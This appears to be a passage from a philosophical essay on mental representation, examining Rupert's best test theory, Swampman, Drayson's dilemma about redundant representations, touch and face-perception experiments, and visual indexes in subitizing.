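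One of Shea's examples is the cognitive map in the rat's hippocampus, a region of the brain. If the links between cells match the paths between places, and the rat chooses a route by following the links, it is using the correspondence. If two cells are linked but a wall separates the places they represent, the map is wrong, which explains why the rat runs into the wall. The frog's fibres also form a kind of map, since different fibres respond to different parts of the scene. But if each fibre just triggers a snap in its own direction, the frog doesn't use the relations between the fibres.

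On Shea's approach, correct representation helps to explain success at a task. Since the frog's task is to get fed, this again seems to favour food as the content of its inner state. Yetman objects to the link with success, because a walker who aligns the map's compass rose the wrong way round and ignores half its directions will reliably get lost but still has a map. This is true of paper maps, but their makers have already given them content. It is less clear why anyone would call a rat's inner "map" a map of the maze if the rat had always run the wrong way by following it.

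### Rupert's best test theory

Rupert's own theory makes no use of the functions of particular states. He supposes that people think partly in simple inner symbols, which he calls *terms*, and asks which *natural kind* each term refers to. A natural kind is roughly a kind that sciences such as chemistry and biology find useful, like gold or horses. For each kind K and term *t*, Rupert defines a success rate:

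success rate of K for *t* = (number of times members of K have caused *t*) ÷ (number of times members of K have caused any term)

The term refers to the kind with the highest success rate. Suppose that a girl has a term *t* that we would expect to mean *horse*, and that her life so far includes these encounters:

| Kind | Times it caused any term | Times it caused *t* | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
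| Horses | 200 | 190 | 0.95 |
| Cows | 300 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Okapis | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

If we set the okapis aside for now, the term refers to horses, and the girl was mistaken on the six occasions when a cow caused it, perhaps on dark nights. The share of her horse-thoughts that horses caused does not matter. Rupert suggests that horses might cause only 5% of his own, since most of them come from conversation or from other thoughts.

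Without the restriction to natural kinds, an odd group could have a higher rate than the horses. If we add the six misleading cows, the group "horses, or cows in the dark that look like horses" has caused *t* on 196 of 206 occasions, a rate of about 0.951. Rupert excludes this group because no science has any use for it. Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that he needs the restriction, given his other assumptions.

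If we count the two okapis that the girl saw at a zoo and took for horses, the bare formula implies that *t* refers to okapis and that she has been wrong about horses all her life. Similarly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the theory, a term refers to a kind that caused it on three occasions out of three rather than a kind that caused it on four out of six.

Rupert partly answers this by requiring the winning rate to be higher than the others by a statistically significant margin. Two encounters with okapis are too few to establish that. If the ten failures had fallen at random among the 202 encounters with horses and okapis, there would still be about a 90% chance that both okapis caused *t*. But Rupert also says that when two kinds have roughly equal rates, well above all others, the term refers to both. The girl's term then refers to horses and okapis, so she made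 no mistake at the zoo, and the disjunction problem returns on a small scale.

More encounters would help. If she later sees 18 more okapis and none of them causes *t*, the okapis' success rate falls to 0.10 and the term refers to horses alone. However, Rupert calculates success rates as of a given time, so she would still not have been mistaken on the day of the visit. One could instead treat the two encounters as a sample of how she would respond to okapis in general, as in a significance test. But Rupert's formula counts only actual encounters. He mentions counting hypothetical ones as a possibility but leaves the question open.

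Small samples matter more to the theory than an example about horses suggests. Rupert intends this part of the theory for terms whose reference does not depend on the thinker's intentions, such as an infant's term for *object*. He expects to find these terms mainly in very young children, who have met many kinds of thing only once or twice. He also doubts that frogs are a good guide to human thought, since people usually deliberate between seeing and acting. If we apply the formula to the frog anyway, flies, beetles and worms may all score near the top, which would make the content close to *food*. But lead is a natural kind too, and if two pellets are the only lead the frog ever meets, lead's success rate is 2 out of 2.

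### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. Suppose the copy is of the man who met Charlie, and it walks into the square, sees Charlie and says hello. Artiga (2012) reports that many people think this Swampman has representations, since he would behave and even talk as people do. The case is a problem for any theory that makes content depend on the past.

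If content comes from natural selection, Swampman has none, because he has no ancestors. He has none on Dretske's theory either, because he has never learned anything. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts a similar result for Swampman's first moments but thinks he would acquire content as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results. On Fodor's theory, he has content from the start, because his neurons obey the same laws as those of the man he duplicates, and Fodor's conditions do not depend on how they came to do so.

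On the best test theory, every success rate for a newly made Swampman is 0 divided by 0. Rupert counts this as 0, so no kind has the highest rate and Swampman's terms refer to nothing. But if the first thing to cause his horse-term is a cow on a dark night, and he has met no other cow, the success rate for cows is 1 and the term refers to cows. One way to avoid this is to count what would have caused the term in other situations. Artiga describes Jesse Prinz's theory that a person's concept is about dogs partly because dogs would have caused it in nearby possible situations.

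How serious a problem Swampman poses depends on the content in question. He has never met Charlie, so it is reasonable to deny that he recognises Charlie, and a psychologist could not explain his hello by citing a meeting at the grocery. It is harder to accept that he cannot think about dogs while he is stepping round one. Defenders of historical theories can reply that a theory of content should provide what psychologists need, and psychologists never have to explain the behaviour of someone who came into existence a moment ago. That reply is fair, but it is still odd that two creatures with identical brains, on the same street, would need different explanations for stepping round the same dog.

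The theories differ in what they require for a state to have content:

| Theory | Current causal links | History | Function | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's informational theory | Not sufficient | Yes: a learning period | In later versions | No |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Yes: laws, with one on which the others depend | No | No | No |
| Teleosemantics | Not sufficient | Yes: usually natural selection | Yes | No |
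| Shea's theory | Correlation is one option | Yes: selection or learning, for example | Yes: a task | The other option, if the system uses it |
| Rupert's best test theory | Not sufficient | Yes: a record of what has caused each term | No | No |

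## Touch sharpened by sight: many representations of the same thing

The frog's fly detector and the girl's horse-term are single states, and a theory of content has to explain what each is about. The theories all allow one creature to have several states about the same thing. On the best test theory, for example, horses could have the highest success rate for any number of the girl's terms. Rupert thinks that brains are full of such duplicates and that people do better at a task when more of them act together. He begins with evidence about how finely people can feel what is touching their arm.

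### Two points on the forearm

When two points are pressed against a person's forearm, she feels two touches if they are well apart but only one if they are close enough together. The smallest distance at which she still feels two is her *two-point threshold*, so a lower threshold means finer touch. Kennett, Taylor-Clarke and Haggard (2001), in *Noninformative vision improves the spatial resolution of touch in humans*, measured this threshold while varying what people could see.

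As Rupert describes experiments of this type, the arm lies in an enclosure with a window that lets the person see the arm but not the points. Kennett and her colleagues kept the direction of gaze the same whether or not the arm was visible. People had finer touch when they could see the arm, and finer still when they saw it magnified.

Control tests confirmed that the sight of the arm gave no information about the touches, so participants could not have been counting the points by eye. Seeing a neutral object in the same place did not help, so they were not just attending more closely to that place. Kennett and colleagues suggest that seeing the arm may quickly reorganise the *receptive fields* of touch cells in the brain (the patches of skin the cells respond to). If each cell responded to a smaller patch, two nearby points would be easier to tell apart. The same three researchers later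 recorded the brain's electrical response to touch and found that seeing the arm strengthened an early part of it (Taylor-Clarke, Kennett and Haggard, 2002, *Vision Modulates Somatosensory Cortical Processing*). Sight therefore seems to affect how the brain processes a touch and not only how people answer the question.

Rupert explains the result by positing an additional representation. A touch on the arm activates representations in the primary somatosensory cortex, the first area of the cortex to process touch. Seeing the arm activates others in multisensory areas, which combine sight and touch. There are therefore at least two representations of the patch of skin, as we would expect from the number thesis. They represent the same patch, as the redundancy thesis requires. When they act together, the person makes finer distinctions, which we would normally attribute to closer attention.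 This joint effect illustrates the coordination thesis.

The two representations may not have the same content. The person sees her arm but not the points, so if the touch representation's content is that two points are pressing here, the visual one doesn't share it. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* lists several other candidates for the content, including the whole arm, a part of it, and the strength of the touch. Rupert allows that the visual representation may be an image of the whole arm, only part of which has the same content as the touch representation. That partial overlap seems enough for this task, since the person has to judge where on her skin the points are.

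The effect of magnification is harder to explain by the number of representations. A person who looks through a lens still sees one arm, yet her touch improves further. Rupert proposes that the touch cells take on more detailed content from the multisensory ones, which is a case of internal externalism. He could add that a larger image activates more visual units, but the experiment doesn't show this.

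### When seeing the arm does not help

If an extra representation of the arm improves touch, we would expect it to do so in many tasks. Press, Taylor-Clarke and colleagues (2004) tested touch in four tasks in *Visual enhancement of touch in spatial body representation*. The participant's left arm lay in a box under a half-silvered mirror. She saw her arm when the light in the box was on, and the reflection of a strip of white paper in the same place when it was off. A small device tapped or vibrated against her skin, and she pressed a key in response as fast as she could.

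| Task | Seeing the arm | Seeing the paper | Effect of seeing the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| React to a tap | 250 ms | 247 ms | None |
| Say whether a vibration had a brief gap | 72.4% correct | 76.5% correct | Less accurate |
| Say which of two places, 45 mm apart, received a tap | 501 ms | 478 ms | Slower |
| The same with the places about 23 mm apart | 514 ms | 555 ms | Faster |

Seeing the arm helped only in the last task, which was both spatial and close to the limit of what the 18 participants could feel. They made slightly more errors when they saw the arm, but the difference was not significant, and two further analyses indicated that they had not simply traded accuracy for speed. In the two-point test, someone who sees her arm might just become more willing to answer "two". In this task she had to say which place was tapped, so a preference for "two" could not have helped her. *Non-informative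 vision improves spatial tactile discrimination on the shoulder* (Leo, Nataletti and Brayda, 2020) reports a similar limit. People who watched live video of their shoulder judged the number of touches on it better but were no more sensitive to faint ones.

Rupert can explain part of this pattern. On his view, the number of representations with the *relevant* content matters. An image of the arm represents where things are on the skin but not whether a vibration paused, so it should help people tell places apart but not detect pauses. But seeing the arm made people slower at distinguishing places 45 mm apart, which is also a spatial task. They may have needed no help with such an easy task, but that wouldn't explain why seeing the arm slowed them down. Press and colleagues had no specific explanation for the slowing either. Their results suggest that even when an extra representation has relevant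 content, whether it helps depends heavily on what the task requires.

### A loop in working memory

Another of Rupert's examples comes from Patricia Goldman-Rakic's research of the 1980s, much of it on monkeys. She studied *working memory*, the ability to keep something in mind briefly after it has gone from view. She proposed that early visual areas register the features of a scene and activate a representation in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. This activates a corresponding representation in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which then reactivates the parietal one. The loop continues while the animal needs the information. She argued that human brains work similarly, partly because damage to the same region causes similar problems in people.

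The parietal and prefrontal units are separate vehicles that represent the same fact about the surroundings. If something disrupts the loop, fewer of these redundant representations are active, and performance drops. Rupert takes this to support the coordination thesis.

The drop may also occur because each part of the loop is needed to reactivate the other. Similarly, when two people are hitting a ball back and forth, the rally ends if one of them leaves, and a spectator standing on the court doesn't restore it, even though there are two people again. The example is therefore good evidence that the brain has two representations of one thing, but weaker evidence that having two is what helps.

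The same is true of several cases that Rupert mentions briefly. On a widely held account of vision, one pathway in the brain identifies a cup while another guides the hand towards it, and both may represent the cup. Other research distinguishes three systems that detect motion. Edouard Machery argues that people have several separate structures for cows, such as lists of features, definitions and ideals, rather than a single concept. If he is right, a person has several representations of cows for her one word "cow", and the estimate that people have about as many basic representations as words looks much too low. But these structures do different things, and nothing in the examples suggests that a person thinks better about cows just because more of them are active. The examples support the number and redundancy theses, but they don't do much to support the coordination thesis.

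### Faces that nobody reports seeing

Rupert's example of many units with the same content in one place is an experiment on vision. In *The relationship between cortical activation and perception investigated with invisible stimuli*, Moutoussis and Zeki (2002) relied on the fact that red in one eye and green in the other can fuse into yellow. They showed people simple two-coloured drawings of faces and houses, with a separate image for each eye. When both eyes received the same colours, people saw the drawing. When one eye received red on green and the other green on red, the colours cancelled out and people saw a plain coloured field.

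Seven people viewed these drawings in a brain scanner and pressed a button for "face", "house" or "nothing". They reported seeing the colour-cancelled drawings on only 5 to 10% of trials, and the researchers analysed these trials separately. Before the scan, the same people had to choose between face and house on every trial. They were right 98.2% of the time with matching colours and 52.7% with opposite colours, where guessing would give 50%. The best score with opposite colours was 59.4%, which Moutoussis and Zeki attributed to moments when the two images did not quite fuse.

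An area that responds more to faces than to houses did so even when people saw nothing, and so did an area that responds more to houses than to faces. These areas were generally less active than when people saw the drawings. Moutoussis and Zeki conclude that processing and perception happen in the same areas, which are more active when the person sees something, and that no separate area turns one into the other.

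Rupert proposes that "more active" means that more representations are active. On this account, the face area contains many clusters of neurons that each represent the same face. A hidden face activates some of these clusters and a visible face activates more, and the person is more likely to report a face when more clusters are active. This would be the clearest case of his view, since it involves many representations rather than just two. It also requires him to add the most to the data, because Moutoussis and Zeki measured the level of activity in the area and did not count representations.

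### Drayson's dilemma

Drayson applies her dilemma to the touch and face examples and to one about movement. If the brain's processes treat the units alike, the units are realizers of one vehicle. If the units do different jobs, those jobs explain the behaviour, rather than the number of units.

If the number of representations explains the improvement in touch, then replacing the visual representation with another, such as an auditory one, should improve touch just as much, because there would still be two. Drayson thinks this unlikely. In her view, a better explanation is that the visual representation does something the touch representation cannot, perhaps because different processes have access to it.

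Her example about movement is similar. When the brain sends a command to move an arm, it also uses a copy of the command to simulate the result, so it can correct a mistake before the arm goes wrong. Rupert counts the copy as a further representation of the same action, but the copy helps because it drives the simulation. A memory of performing the action would also be a further representation of it, but would be unlikely to correct the movement as well.

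The face example gives the opposite result. One cluster for a face could probably replace another, so the number of clusters may well matter. But then there is no reason to call the clusters distinct vehicles, since nobody has shown that any process treats them differently. Drayson even doubts that the extra activity consists of extra representations.

She also explains why Rupert may have overlooked the alternative. He is right that content alone cannot explain the difference between one active unit and twenty-five, but it doesn't follow that the number of units explains it. The explanation could instead be what each vehicle does, as with Lois Lane's two representations of Superman. Rupert would have to show that this kind of explanation fails in his examples.

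### Trying the substitution

Rupert claims that touch improves when more representations of *the same thing* are active, so an auditory representation is a fair replacement for the visual one only if it also represents the arm. He would not expect the sound of a passing car to help, any more than the strip of paper did.

*Apparent increase in lip size influences two-point discrimination* (Ambron and Coslett, 2023) reports that after an anaesthetic cream made people's lips feel larger, they became better at noticing that two points were touching their lips. The larger their lips felt, the better they did. A second experiment, with a larger group and a comparison without the cream, showed that practice did not explain the improvement. So it seems that a change in how people represent a part of their body can sharpen touch even if they don't see that part.

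This result weakens Drayson's suggestion that the representation may help because it is visual. It does not establish Rupert's alternative, because the cream may have changed an existing representation of the lips instead of adding one. Felt size may also not be the whole explanation, since the cream acts on the skin and an ordinary moisturising cream improved performance too. But the result does suggest that seeing the arm and feeling swollen lips have something in common that matters for touch, which could be an additional representation or a larger or more detailed one.

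Another experiment also suggests that the content matters. In *Noninformative Vision of Body Movements can Enhance Tactile Discrimination*, Suzuishi and Hidaka (2022) showed people only white dots that traced the outline and movement of a hand. Participants had finer touch after seeing the moving dots than after seeing still ones. When the researchers scrambled the dots so that they lost the shape of a hand, the movement no longer helped. Rupert would predict this, since scrambled dots don't represent a hand. But Drayson can accept it too, because a visual representation may need the right content to do its own job.

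### Interchangeable for one process, distinct for another

Rupert's possible reply to the dilemma was that units with different jobs might still send signals to one area where only their total matters. Suppose the man in the square has twenty-five units for Charlie. Some help produce Charlie's name, some help guide a handshake, and others call up the memory of the grocery. All twenty-five also send a signal to one other area, and the man says hello when at least fifteen of these signals arrive.

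If we replace one active unit with another, the total stays the same and he still says hello. The number of active units explains the greeting, and it passes Drayson's test. But the units are still distinct vehicles, because the processes that produce names do not treat them alike. If we remove the units that feed those processes, he may say hello but be unable to say to whom.

An election is similar. Voters differ in many ways, and a tax office has to treat them as different people, but only the number of votes decides who wins. It would be odd to conclude from this that there is only one voter.

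Drayson could still answer that the units are interchangeable for the area that adds up their signals, so their being distinct vehicles does not explain the greeting. That is true, but a psychologist who wants to predict the greeting has to count units that she has good reason to treat as different vehicles for other purposes, and Rupert does not seem to need more than that.

So the dilemma does not show that Rupert's view is incoherent, but to support it he needs a case in which representations do different jobs in some areas while only their total matters in another. None of his examples yet shows both. In the touch example, two representations do different jobs, but there is no sign of an area in which only their total matters. The face example may have such an area, but nothing indicates that the clusters do different jobs anywhere else.

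Drayson offers Rupert another solution. Psychologists need vehicles to explain cases like Lois Lane's, which concern the thoughts of a whole person. The representations in Rupert's examples belong to processes that the person is unaware of, and perhaps no such cases arise there. If so, psychologists could sort these representations by content alone. Two representations of the same face would be two *tokens* of one type, as the two "the"s in a sentence are two tokens of one word, and psychologists could count them without claiming that they are distinct vehicles. Drayson leaves open whether such cases arise there, and thinks Rupert might have to give up his sharp distinction between psychology and neuroscience.

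Treating the clusters in the face area as tokens of one type would save the coordination thesis but weaken the case for the number thesis. When Rupert says that people have far more representations than words, he means representations that differ from each other as differently spelled words do. A thousand copies of "the" on a page are many tokens of one word. Likewise, if the clusters are tokens of one type, their number is no evidence of how many different representations the brain has.

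### Poison and expertise

If the hungry person who thinks of poison follows the rule "if it is poison, do not eat", a single representation of poison should be enough to stop her, however many representations of food are active. Rupert suspects that many representations of poison are active in such cases. He adds that even if a single representation determines what she does, some more specialised process had to produce it and pass it on. Groups of representations may have competed within that process, with the larger group winning.

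This is possible, but it makes the view more modest. The number of representations would explain how the thought of poison became available, and the thought's content, together with the rule, would explain why she does not eat. It also makes the view harder to test, because the counting now happens inside a process that outputs a single representation.

Expertise raises a different problem, because a learner driver concentrates on every gear change, while an experienced driver changes gear with hardly a thought. If attention goes with more active representations, the learner should have more of them, yet the experienced driver does better. Rupert replies that the two are good at different things. The learner can carefully describe what she is doing, and may have many representations in the processes that produce speech. The expert has developed more representations in the processes that guide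 the action, and those may have little connection with speech.

Rupert needs to say in advance where the extra representations should be. Otherwise, one can always find a place for them after seeing who performed better. His reply suggests the prediction that practice increases the number of units with the same content in the areas that control the skill. If practice instead left fewer units active there while performance improved, the expert would be a counterexample.

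### Number or strength

Even in the face area, where an explanation based on the number of active units looks most promising, brain scans cannot separate that number from the strength of each unit's activity. Suppose *n* units are active and each adds an amount *a* to the signal, so that the scanner measures roughly *n* × *a*. A visible face might activate 25 units at a strength of 1, for a signal of 25. If a hidden face produces a signal of only 10, then either 10 units are active at full strength or all 25 are active at a strength of 0.4. Rupert's view requires something like the first. For touch, too, a smaller number of active units is only one of several possible explanations. *Visual and spatial modulation of tactile extinction* suggests that seeing the body may help patients with damage to the right side of the brain either by recruiting a higher proportion of neurons or by making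 their firing more synchronous, and more synchronous firing would require neither more neurons nor stronger activity.

*Reproducibility Distinguishes Conscious from Nonconscious Neural Representations* (Schurger, 2010) used the colour-cancelling method with twelve people and examined the pattern of brain activity instead of its overall level. The participants guessed whether each drawing showed a face or a house and bet on their answer. When the drawings were hidden, they were right 54% of the time and bet no more when they were right than when they were wrong. A computer program trained on activity in the temporal lobes could tell faces from houses with 63% accuracy when people saw the drawings and 58% when they did not. But a program trained on activity from visible drawings did no better than chance on activity from hidden ones, and vice versa.

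Schurger then treated the activity on each trial as an arrow whose length gives the strength of the activity and whose direction gives its pattern. In the small regions that were most informative about hidden drawings, the direction varied less from trial to trial when people saw the drawings than when they did not, but the length did not differ.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that a visible face just activates more of the units that a hidden face activates, or that it activates the same units more strongly. In either case, the arrow should be longer and a program trained on visible faces should have some success with hidden ones. Rupert could say that the additional units are somewhere else, and the informative regions for visible and hidden drawings did overlap very little. That would fit distinct vehicles quite well, but it would differ from a single area packed with duplicates.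 The result is far from decisive, as the programs were not very accurate and twelve people may be too few to reveal a small difference in strength. Schurger also accepts earlier evidence that strength is one of the factors.

People's errors in locating a touch could be one sign of many representations. If 25 units each give a noisy estimate of where the touch is, and their errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a fifth of the error of a single one, because error shrinks with the square root of the number of units. Making one unit 25 times stronger doesn't have this effect, since its error grows along with its signal. Press and colleagues mention a mechanism of this sort, in which seeing the arm reduces noise by making more neurons respond. In practice, neurons share some of their errors. If the correlation between any two units is 0.1, 25 units reduce the error to about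 37% of a single unit's, and no number of units can bring it below about 32%. A stronger signal would also help if the noise came in later, in the area that reads the units, so researchers would need to know where the noise arises.

A more direct test would change number and strength separately. In an animal that has learned to report what it sees, researchers could record the individual units for a given face, silence half of them and make the others twice as active. The total signal would stay the same, so if the animal reported the face less often, number would matter independently of strength. They could then repeat the test with a different half. If the result depended on which half they silenced, that would support Drayson's explanation by separate jobs. Otherwise, the units would be interchangeable for that report, and the researchers would still have to find another task in which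 they are not interchangeable before calling them distinct vehicles.

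## Visual pointers: representations that take their content from other representations

Rupert suggests that touch cells take on finer detail from cells that also respond to sight. This would be an example of internal externalism, but the touch experiments do not test his suggestion. He has a better example in research on how people follow moving objects and count a few objects at a glance.

### Pointers that follow objects

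Suppose six dots drift across a screen among many others that look the same, and someone has to judge whether the six form a straight line. Her visual system must first pick them out. It can't do this by describing them, because only their positions distinguish them from the other dots, and the positions keep changing. Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, uses cases like this to argue that vision relies on a few *visual indexes*, inner pointers that attach to objects without describing them. He compares them to the words "this" and "that".

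On his theory, early vision divides a scene into clusters of features, most of which correspond to separate objects. The clusters compete for four or five indexes, and something that suddenly appears is especially likely to get one. The index then stays with its object when the object moves or changes colour, a bit like a finger kept on a moving coin. Later processes can use the index to go straight to the object, check whether it is red, or direct the eyes or a hand towards it.

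In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) tested whether people can follow several objects in this way. Seven students watched ten white crosses on a screen. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students had to keep their eyes on a square in the centre, and the researchers monitored their eye movements to check that they did. They had to press a key if one of the crosses that had flashed turned briefly into a solid square. Even with five crosses to follow, they responded to 85.6% of these changes, and they did better with fewer. Individual students missed 0 to 8% of the changes with one cross and 6 to 28% with five.

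Since the crosses looked the same, the students could identify the right ones only by keeping track of them. But they might have done this one cross at a time, moving their attention to each in turn, remembering where it was, and looking for the cross nearest that place on the next round. In a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which, by their calculation, this strategy would succeed no more than about 40% of the time, and people succeeded 87% of the time.

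That calculation depends on how fast attention can move. Later researchers have argued that attention may be able to jump between objects in about 33 milliseconds, in which case the one-at-a-time strategy could do much better. Others accept that people follow the crosses simultaneously but doubt that the number of pointers is fixed. They attribute the limit to interference between nearby objects. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can track several objects than that they do it with exactly four or five indexes.

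### Counting at a glance

People can say almost immediately how many dots are on a screen if there are no more than about four. Psychologists call this *subitizing*. In typical experiments, each additional dot up to four adds about 40 to 100 milliseconds to the time people take to answer, and each one after that adds about 250 to 350. This is puzzling if people always count by finding a dot, adding one and marking the dot as counted. Trick and Pylyshyn (1988) observe in *Spatial attention and subitizing* that the time should then be a simple function of the number of dots.

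*Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?* (Trick and Pylyshyn, 1994) explains the difference using visual indexes. *Subitizing, Visual Indexes, and Attention* (Pelland, 2024) describes the account as having two stages. First, all the dots get indexes at once. A later process matches the active indexes with number words in order, starting from "one", and the last word is the answer. Three dots take slightly longer than two because there is one more word to retrieve. With seven dots there are not enough indexes, so the person has to move her attention across the screen and remember which dots she has already counted.

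If this is right, people should be unable to subitize objects that do not easily attract separate indexes. They cannot subitize Os scattered among Qs, or squares drawn one inside another, although they easily subitize the same squares side by side. In another experiment, Trick and Pylyshyn (1994) varied where people were attending. When the location of attention affected how quickly people enumerated the items, it mattered more for five or more items than for one to four, as we would expect if only the larger numbers require attention to move.

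Pelland also describes experiments in which people counted afterimages left by a flashgun. An afterimage moves with the eyes, so a person cannot look from one dot to the next. People still counted small numbers accurately but made more mistakes than usual with larger ones, even when the afterimages lasted up to a minute. In another study, people subitized dots while tracking moving objects. The more objects they tracked, the fewer dots they could subitize, which suggests that both tasks use the same limited supply of indexes.

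Some evidence also counts against the account. Balakrishnan and Ashby (1991) found that a model with one slope for small numbers and a steeper one for large numbers did not fit response times well, so the change at about four may be less sharp than the averages suggest. In another experiment, dots appeared without warning while people were judging which arm of a cross was longer, and people reported the number of dots accurately only when there were one or two. Some researchers conclude that subitizing requires attention, whereas indexes are supposed to attach automatically. Pelland answers that they confuse the attention a person gives to a task with the process that attaches the indexes. Pylyshyn accepts that tracking may take a lot of effort, and for that reason has stopped calling indexing "preattentive".

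### Counting the pointers

When the person says "three", she is talking about the dots. But on Trick and Pylyshyn's account, the process that produced her answer counted active indexes. Rupert concludes that this process represents the number of objects by representing the number of active indexes.

A cloakroom attendant can find out how many guests are still at a party by counting the coats. If one guest came without a coat, the attendant may count the coats correctly and still give the wrong number of guests. A comparable mistake seems possible in vision. If one of four dots disappeared but its index stayed active for a moment, a person counting the dots might still say "four". The process would have counted the indexes correctly but got the number of dots wrong, which would be a reason to say that it represents both.

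One difficulty is that the indexes may not be representations. Pelland holds that they contribute to representation but aren't representational themselves, because they track objects without representing their properties. According to Pylyshyn, an index can refer to an object but can't misrepresent it, because it doesn't represent the object *as* anything. If an index slips from one cross to another, it presumably just refers to the second cross, and the mistake is the person's belief that this cross was one of those that flashed.

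By Rupert's fairly undemanding standard, an index is a representation because it stands for an object, and its doing so helps explain what the person does. On a stricter standard, the counting process might still represent inner states, but those states would not themselves be representations. The example would then not be the kind Rupert needs, because internal externalism concerns relations between *vehicles*.

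### Three forms of internal externalism

Suppose a vehicle *s* in someone's brain is about Charlie, and another vehicle, *r*, is connected to it. Rupert allows that *r* may represent *s* itself, take on the content of *s* and so be about Charlie, or do both. Content that one vehicle takes on from another in the same system is *inherited content*.

Rupert thinks the idea looks almost trivial if we consider the pointers that programmers use. Suppose cell 40 in a phone's memory holds Charlie's number, and cell 12 holds only "40", the address of that cell. Cell 12 then represents cell 40, and would still do so if the phone's owner replaced Charlie's number with Diana's. Now suppose a button for the owner's favourite contact makes the phone read the address in cell 12, go to cell 40 and dial the number there. For making calls, cell 12 represents Charlie's number, or Diana's after the replacement.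 If the phone also uses the address to correct a wrong digit in cell 40, cell 12 must represent both the cell and the number.

The phone could instead have copied Charlie's number into cell 12. Cell 12 would also have taken its content from cell 40, but it would have kept Charlie's number after the owner changed cell 40 to Diana's. So inheriting content may mean copying it once or continuing to depend on the source, and Rupert's description seems to allow either.

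Engineers decided what the addresses in a phone stand for, so the example doesn't explain how one brain state could come to represent another without anyone deciding that it should. Rupert suggests that the role of *r* in the brain, or its evolutionary history, could determine whether it inherits the content of *s*. In his account, the link might develop when *s* activates *r* during the person's encounters with Charlie, and *r* happens to make her better at dealing with him. This success strengthens the link, and *r* comes to help guide her behavior towards him.

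It can be hard to tell whether one representation takes its content from another, as with the loop in working memory. If the prefrontal units can point to different parietal units at different times, as cell 12 can point to different cells, they take their content from the parietal units. But if each prefrontal unit always goes with the same feature of the scene, the parietal unit may only be the route by which that feature activates it. Rupert admits that the facts here are unclear.

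Comparing exact twins can't reveal inherited content, since their brains contain the same connections. Comparing single vehicles would be more useful. Suppose that two people have both met Charlie and Diana, and that their *r* units are exactly alike. In one person, *r* is connected to a vehicle for Charlie, and in the other to a vehicle for Diana. If the two *r* units differ in content as a result, something outside each unit but inside the person's head helps to fix the unit's content.

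### Predicting a movement

Rupert finds a less certain example in the control of movement, where a process called a *forward model* uses a copy of the brain's command, called the *efference copy*, to simulate the resulting movement.

The efference copy represents the same action as the command, but that alone is weak evidence that the copy represents the command. A photocopy of a letter about Charlie is also about Charlie, but it isn't about the original letter.

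Rupert therefore considers a more specific design, in which the brain uses the same forward model for both arms. When someone reaches for a hat on a high shelf, the model would predict that the arm will not reach high enough, but it would need a pointer back to the source of the command to determine which arm that is. Research has found areas of the brain that seem to represent actions regardless of which limb performs them. However, Rupert acknowledges that this research did not concern forward models or the cerebellum, where researchers think forward models are. If each arm has its own forward model, the brain doesn't need such a pointer.

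The brain also seems to predict the signals it will receive from the arm. A correct prediction cancels the signal, while a mismatch leads to correction and learning. Rupert suggests that the prediction refers to a type of signal, and only through it to the arm's position, much as someone waiting for the doorbell is waiting for a guest. But a prediction that represented the arm's position directly could be just as useful for correcting movements, so evidence that the brain predicts these signals doesn't favour his description.

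### Where the borrowing ends

If every vehicle took its content from another, none would have any content to pass on. Rupert avoids this problem because he claims only that vehicles *can* take their content from others. He allows that *s* may have taken its content from a further vehicle, but the chain has to end with a vehicle that is related to the world in some other way.

Visual indexes could provide such an ending. Pylyshyn argues that if people could pick things out only by concepts, and explain those concepts only by further concepts, their thoughts would never make contact with particular objects. An index makes contact because the object itself causes the index to attach to it.

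In the working-memory loop, the two representations keep reactivating each other after the thing they represent has gone from view. Visual processing activated the parietal representation while the thing was still in view, and this can explain what both representations are about afterwards. The problem would return if each representation had its content only because of the other, since then neither would be about anything.

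### Representing and being caused

A harder problem is to distinguish an inner state that represents another from one that is merely caused by it. Almost every brain state responds to the world through other states, so if each represented the state before it, almost all of them would have inherited content.

Rupert's best test theory has trouble avoiding this result. In the earlier example, horses caused the girl's term *t* on 190 of 200 occasions, a success rate of 0.95, and cows and okapis caused it eight times. Suppose that on each of these 198 occasions *t* activated a second term, *r*, which nothing else activates. Horses then have a success rate of 0.95 for *r* too, but *t* has a rate of 198 out of 198, or 1, which is higher by a statistically significant margin. The theory therefore implies that *r* refers to *t* and not to horses, if *t* is a possible referent.

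Rupert could reply that only natural kinds count, and that activations of *t* are not a natural kind. But he also insists that psychology needs to distinguish particular vehicles. It is hard to see why a type of vehicle should be useful enough for psychology but not for his theory of content.

In a kitchen scale, flour stretches a spring, and the spring moves a needle. The needle indicates the weight of the flour, and we have no reason to say that it also represents the spring. One could describe subitizing the same way. The dots activate the indexes, the indexes cause the word "three", and the word is about the dots.

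Rupert can answer that, on his definition, *r* represents *s* only if the correspondence between them helps to explain intelligent behaviour. This is more plausible if the system uses *r* to return to *s* for more information, to change *s*, or to count *s* as one item among several. The phone changes *s* when it uses an address to correct a number. If Trick and Pylyshyn are right that people match indexes with number words one by one, the counting process counts each index as one item among several. But if the process responds only to the indexes' total activity, as the needle responds to the spring, then "is caused by" is enough. The small increase in response time for each dot fits the one-by-one account, although a larger total might also take longer to read. Subitizing is therefore a plausible example of internal externalism, but it depends on whether the process counts the indexes one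 by one, which response times alone do not settle.

### What reports of experience can reveal

Rupert uses internal externalism to question how much people can learn about consciousness by reflecting on their own experience. When someone says "I'm seeing red", some state in her brain controls her choice of words. Rupert assumes that such a state usually inherits its content from the visual state it responds to, so what she says may well be true.

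Philosophers often want to know more than that. David Chalmers argues that an account of what the brain does cannot explain certain qualities of experience, such as what it is like to smell a rose. Many people find this convincing because of how their own experiences seem to them. Rupert objects that a state can repeat the content of a visual state and still be a poor guide to what sort of state the visual state is, how it got its content, or which processes it takes part in. In the same way, someone can read every word of a letter aloud correctly without knowing how the paper was made.

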